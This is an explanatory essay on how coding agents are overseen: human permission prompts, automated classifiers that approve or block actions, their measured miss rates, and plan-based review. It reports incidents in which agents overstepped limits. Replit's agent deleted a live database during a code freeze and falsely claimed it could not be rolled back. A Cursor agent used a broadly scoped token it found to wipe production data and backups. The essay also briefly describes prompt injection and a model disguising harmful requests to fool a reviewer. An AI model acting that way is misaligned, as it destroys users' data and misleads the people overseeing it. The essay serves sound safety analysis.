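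As people gain experience with agents, they also let them run without approvals more often but interrupt them more. New users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that requiring people to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making agents safer, and that people mainly need to be able to step in when it matters. However, stepping in helps only when there is time to do it, as when an agent spends ten minutes rewriting the wrong file, and not when a command deletes a database in seconds.

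### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the research vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it.

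The company ran the same commands through the classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode, which decides whether an action can proceed. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%. People blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

The classifier let through 116 dangerous commands, and the testers blocked only 6 of them. Having the testers review every command the classifier approved would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. This is a small improvement for the hundreds of prompts the second check would require.

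Asking for approval of fewer actions would make better use of reviewers' time, even if reviewers were no more attentive. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous and all the dangerous ones are irreversible. If reviewers catch 13.6% of the dangerous actions and spend ten seconds on each prompt, reviewing every action takes about 20 hours for each dangerous one stopped. Reviewing only the 0.8% of actions that are irreversible takes about ten minutes, because one in eight of those is dangerous. Reviewers would probably also catch a higher percentage, since they would see fewer prompts and a larger share would be dangerous.

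Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work. As with the bank's reviewer, the high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Users are evidently reading the plans, since they reject so many, but a rejected plan wasn't necessarily dangerous. The user may simply have wanted a different approach.

Anthropic also compared real sessions with manual approval to those in auto mode, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. A model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

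That comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because flagged sessions aren't a random sample. Suppose the safety system flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions. The rate of serious harm across all sessions would be at least 0.063% with manual approval and 0.072% in auto mode, so auto mode's apparent advantage could disappear. Users also choose their mode, and those who approve actions by hand may be doing riskier work.

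The experiment also has limits. Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if customers can leave it running for hours. The testers weren't working on their own code and had little to lose by approving a bad command. A programmer whose own customer records were at risk might look more carefully, though perhaps not under a deadline. These differences could change the 13.6% a good deal, but they would have to be very large to close a gap of 75 percentage points.

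The programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but notes that it still lets through 11% of the dangerous commands. He wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

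### What the automated reviewer gets wrong

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can read files and make edits inside the project folder without a check. A fast filter checks all other actions, and the same model takes a slower second look at any it flags. On 10,000 real actions by the company's employees, the filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second look reduced that to 0.4%.

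The second look also let more bad actions through. In 52 real cases where the agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted, the share missed rose from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For instance, a request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the change's history.

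The 0.4% figure means 40 wrong blocks in 10,000 harmless actions. Most do little harm, because the agent receives a reason for the block and usually finds another way to do the job. A person who gets a needless prompt loses time and may read the next one less carefully.

Independent researchers found far more errors when they deliberately made requests vague. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on 128 tasks with clear goals but unclear targets, such as cleaning up old files or cancelling jobs. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went beyond the permitted targets, partly because the classifier didn't check edits inside the project, which made up 36.8% of all actions that changed something. Among the actions it did check, the classifier missed 70.3% of the forbidden ones and blocked 31.9% of the permitted ones.

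Ji and colleagues say this doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the two tests used very different tasks. The vague tasks show what can happen when a user leaves out the limits, but not how often that causes harm in ordinary use.

In November 2026, Yang, Zhou and colleagues repeated the 128 tasks with newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*). Claude Code's automated checker missed 54% of the forbidden actions and wrongly blocked 37% of the permitted ones. Codex's missed 93% and wrongly blocked 10%, and Qwen Code's missed 80% and wrongly blocked 31%.

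Most of the actions the checker missed didn't look dangerous. Of 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the tools had returned. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files, and the answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own. The request didn't mention ownership, so the checker couldn't know that a colleague's files were off limits.

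Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating the permitted scope, such as whose files the agent could delete and from which part of the system. They had the checkers judge the same actions with and without it:

| Checker | Forbidden actions missed, before and after | Permitted actions blocked, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
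| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

The "before" figures differ from the first run because the checkers don't always give the same answer twice. Claude Code's figures are also based on only 24 forbidden actions. But the improvement is large for all three products. Stating the scope reduced both kinds of error, whereas making a checker stricter usually reduces one and increases the other. Using a stronger model didn't reliably help. One replacement model appeared to miss far fewer forbidden actions in Claude Code, but only because it refused to give a verdict at the second stage, and the product treats a missing verdict as a block.

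Stating the scope also changed what the agents did. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with the extra sentence, none proposed a forbidden action in any of the 384 runs. Claude Code left the system in the right state in 94% of tasks, up from 25%. Most users would probably get worse results, because the researchers wrote the sentences from the answer key, while a real user may forget a rule or not know it exists.

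A checker can also lack information about the action itself. If an agent cancels a job by its number, the command doesn't show who owns it. Showing checkers the output of earlier commands helped a good deal once the scope was explicit. Anthropic withholds that output from its classifier because it may contain an attacker's instructions, and withholds the agent's own explanations because they might persuade the classifier to approve a bad action.

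Even the full text of a command may not reveal its effects. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of a standard "clean" command, which is meant to delete old build files. Each project defines what the command does, so in one project it deletes only files that the computer can recreate, while in another it deletes the source code. The paper's system runs each command in a sealed environment, shows an AI reviewer what changed, and restores the earlier state if the reviewer objects.

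On tasks where an ordinary-looking tool hid something harmful, 7.8% of runs with Wu and colleagues' system ended in harm, compared with at least 35.3% for six existing systems. The system blocked only 1.0% of matching tasks where the tool was harmless. Human reviewers would probably also benefit from seeing what an action would do, since "this will delete 4,000 files" is easier to judge than a line of code. But the system can undo only what happens inside its sealed environment. It can't recall an email that has left the company, so Wu and colleagues disable outside connections during the trial run.

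### Automatic review becomes the default

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, although users and administrators could choose another mode. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) notes that a later version made auto mode the starting mode on every plan. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans the following week.

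If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code falls back to manual approval. The testers who reviewed commands manually caught only 5% of the dangerous ones late in a session. But a user who has answered few prompts that day should be less tired than they were, and repeated blocks are a reason to be suspicious.

Anthropic still recommends that people themselves review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. Its earlier account also says that auto mode is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" of such systems. The testers' 13.6% measures how well people do when routine prompts keep coming, so it is weak evidence of how well an engineer would do after setting aside ten minutes to study one risky change.

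Some customers already choose which actions to review. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode and checks each action by hand when the agent is working on live infrastructure, where the stakes are high. A manager at Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages to other people, which are hard to take back.

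OpenAI and Cursor have also replaced most prompts with an automated reviewer. All three products let some actions through unchecked, often because those actions run in a sandbox, a closed-off area that limits what the agent can read, change or connect to. The OpenAI figures in the table come from *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), and the Cursor figures come from *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak).

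| Product | What skips the automated reviewer | What the reviewer blocks | When a person gets a say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Reading files and editing the project | 0.4% of harmless actions in Anthropic's test | When the agent asks, or after repeated blocks |
| Codex | Actions inside the sandbox, 93% of the total in OpenAI's example | About 1% of the actions it checks | When the agent finds no safer way to continue |
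| Cursor | Commands on an approved list or in a sandbox | About 4% of the actions it checks | At least once in about 7% of chats |

In OpenAI's example, 720 of 10,000 actions would have needed a person's approval under the old settings. The automated reviewer approved 713 and denied 7. The agent found a safer alternative for 4 of those, so only 3 actions reached the user. The block rates in the table don't show which reviewer is more careful, because each product sends its reviewer a different mix of actions.

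Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial cases where an agent did too much, but Yang and colleagues found that it missed 93% of forbidden actions. OpenAI's cases involved sending data to the wrong place, weakening security or doing something irreversible. Such actions can look dangerous even to a reviewer that doesn't know the user's unstated rules. OpenAI warns that its testers could mislead the reviewer, and that a model hiding its aims might make a harmful request look innocent.

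Anthropic paid an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test both products against prompt injection. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against Codex with its automated reviewer. But attacks on the newest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even without a reviewer. The comparison therefore mainly shows a difference between the models and gives little evidence about which company's reviewer is better.

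### The database that an agent deleted

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was using Replit's coding agent to build an app for his business community, SaaStr. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a code freeze, when nothing was supposed to change. The agent also falsely told Lemkin that he couldn't roll back the deletion, but he recovered the data himself.

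According to SaaStr, Lemkin had given the agent eleven warnings in capital letters not to make changes. But the agent could ignore the warnings and still run commands, so they didn't work as a review gate. A permission prompt would at least have paused the deletion until Lemkin answered. If he had been as attentive as the average tester in Anthropic's experiment, he would have had about a one in seven chance of blocking it. During a freeze he may have been more alert than the testers, or less alert after more than 100 hours of work on the app.

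Restricted permissions would have prevented the loss whether or not anyone was paying attention. The app used one database for both development and live data, so the agent could reach real records while working on a draft. Replit has since separated the two, and says its agent now reads live data through a copy it can't change. Such limits are inconvenient when live data need correcting, because a person has to make the change or grant access.

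The backup worked, even though the agent's false statement nearly kept Lemkin from trying it. In the earlier loss calculation, restricted permissions reduce the chance of a harmful action, a prompt adds a reviewer with some catch rate, and a backup reduces the loss when both fail. Replit also promised a planning-only mode, in which users could discuss changes without letting the agent make any. SaaStr doubted that this would enforce a code freeze, presumably because the agent could still make changes once the user left it.

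A backup doesn't protect data if the agent can delete it too. In April 2026, an agent in Cursor wiped out a rental software company's live data, causing a 30-hour outage (OECD, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, 2026). The backups were on the same storage volume as the live data, and the agent had found an access token with broad permissions, so one command was enough to delete everything (TechSpot, *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*).

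PocketOS's hosting company, Railway, later recovered the data. Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes on Railway's blog that customers who deleted something through the website already had 48 hours to undo it, but that deletions by software took effect immediately. Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to both. Nobody could have interrupted the agent within nine seconds, but almost any company would notice within two days that its database was missing.

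### The action, the plan or the finished work?

A person can review each action, approve a plan before the agent starts, or examine the finished work. For most tasks, it is best to start with the plan. The user has only one plan to read, can review it before any harm occurs, and can add limits that the agent and its automated reviewer would otherwise have to guess. A plan should include details like the scope sentences that Yang and colleagues added. For example, a user can approve "delete only my own test files from before June" and software can check it, whereas "clean up old files" is too vague. The evidence for starting with the plan is indirect, because neither Yang and colleagues' test nor Claude Code's 39% rejection rate for plans measures how many dangerous plans people would catch.

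Approving a plan doesn't make the agent follow it. Permissions can enforce some limits, and an automated reviewer can check actions against the rest, but the reviewer must treat the plan as binding. In one of Yang's runs with explicit limits, Codex's reviewer approved 16 forbidden actions that it had rated as poorly authorised, mostly on the grounds that they were small or reversible. The user had ruled out deleting a colleague's file, even though that may be a small and reversible mistake.

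Reviewing finished work suits code especially well, since a change can wait as a draft until someone accepts it. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro told Vorwerck that he started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three finished drafts in the morning. A reviewer can read what has changed and run the tests instead of guessing the result from 500 commands. Many programmers seem to prefer this. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), only 30.8% of survey respondents reviewed an agent's changes step by step, and one interviewee said the outcome was what mattered to him.

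Careful review of an agent's code can't undo what the agent did while writing it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports a survey of about 200 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. This is sensible if the agent can change only a draft, but risky if it can also send messages or reach customer data. Developers working on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm approved actions without close review more often than others did, for six of the seven types of action in the survey.

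Finished work can also be hard to check. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had people look for errors in the work of an agent that operated a computer for them. This was difficult partly because the agent's built-in assumptions affected the result and because people's own standards for a correct answer could change. An agreed plan would give the reviewer something fixed to compare the result with, but it wouldn't help if the plan was wrong.

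A person should still approve individual actions that are irreversible or could do serious harm outside the draft, such as payments, messages to customers and changes to live systems. The prompt should explain what the action will do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) criticises "Allow this action?" prompts that give no context, because the user can only guess. For the shop's checkout page, the programmer might approve a plan that limits the agent to the checkout code and a test database, let it work overnight without prompts, and read the draft in the morning. The agent would then need permission only to put the new page in front of customers.
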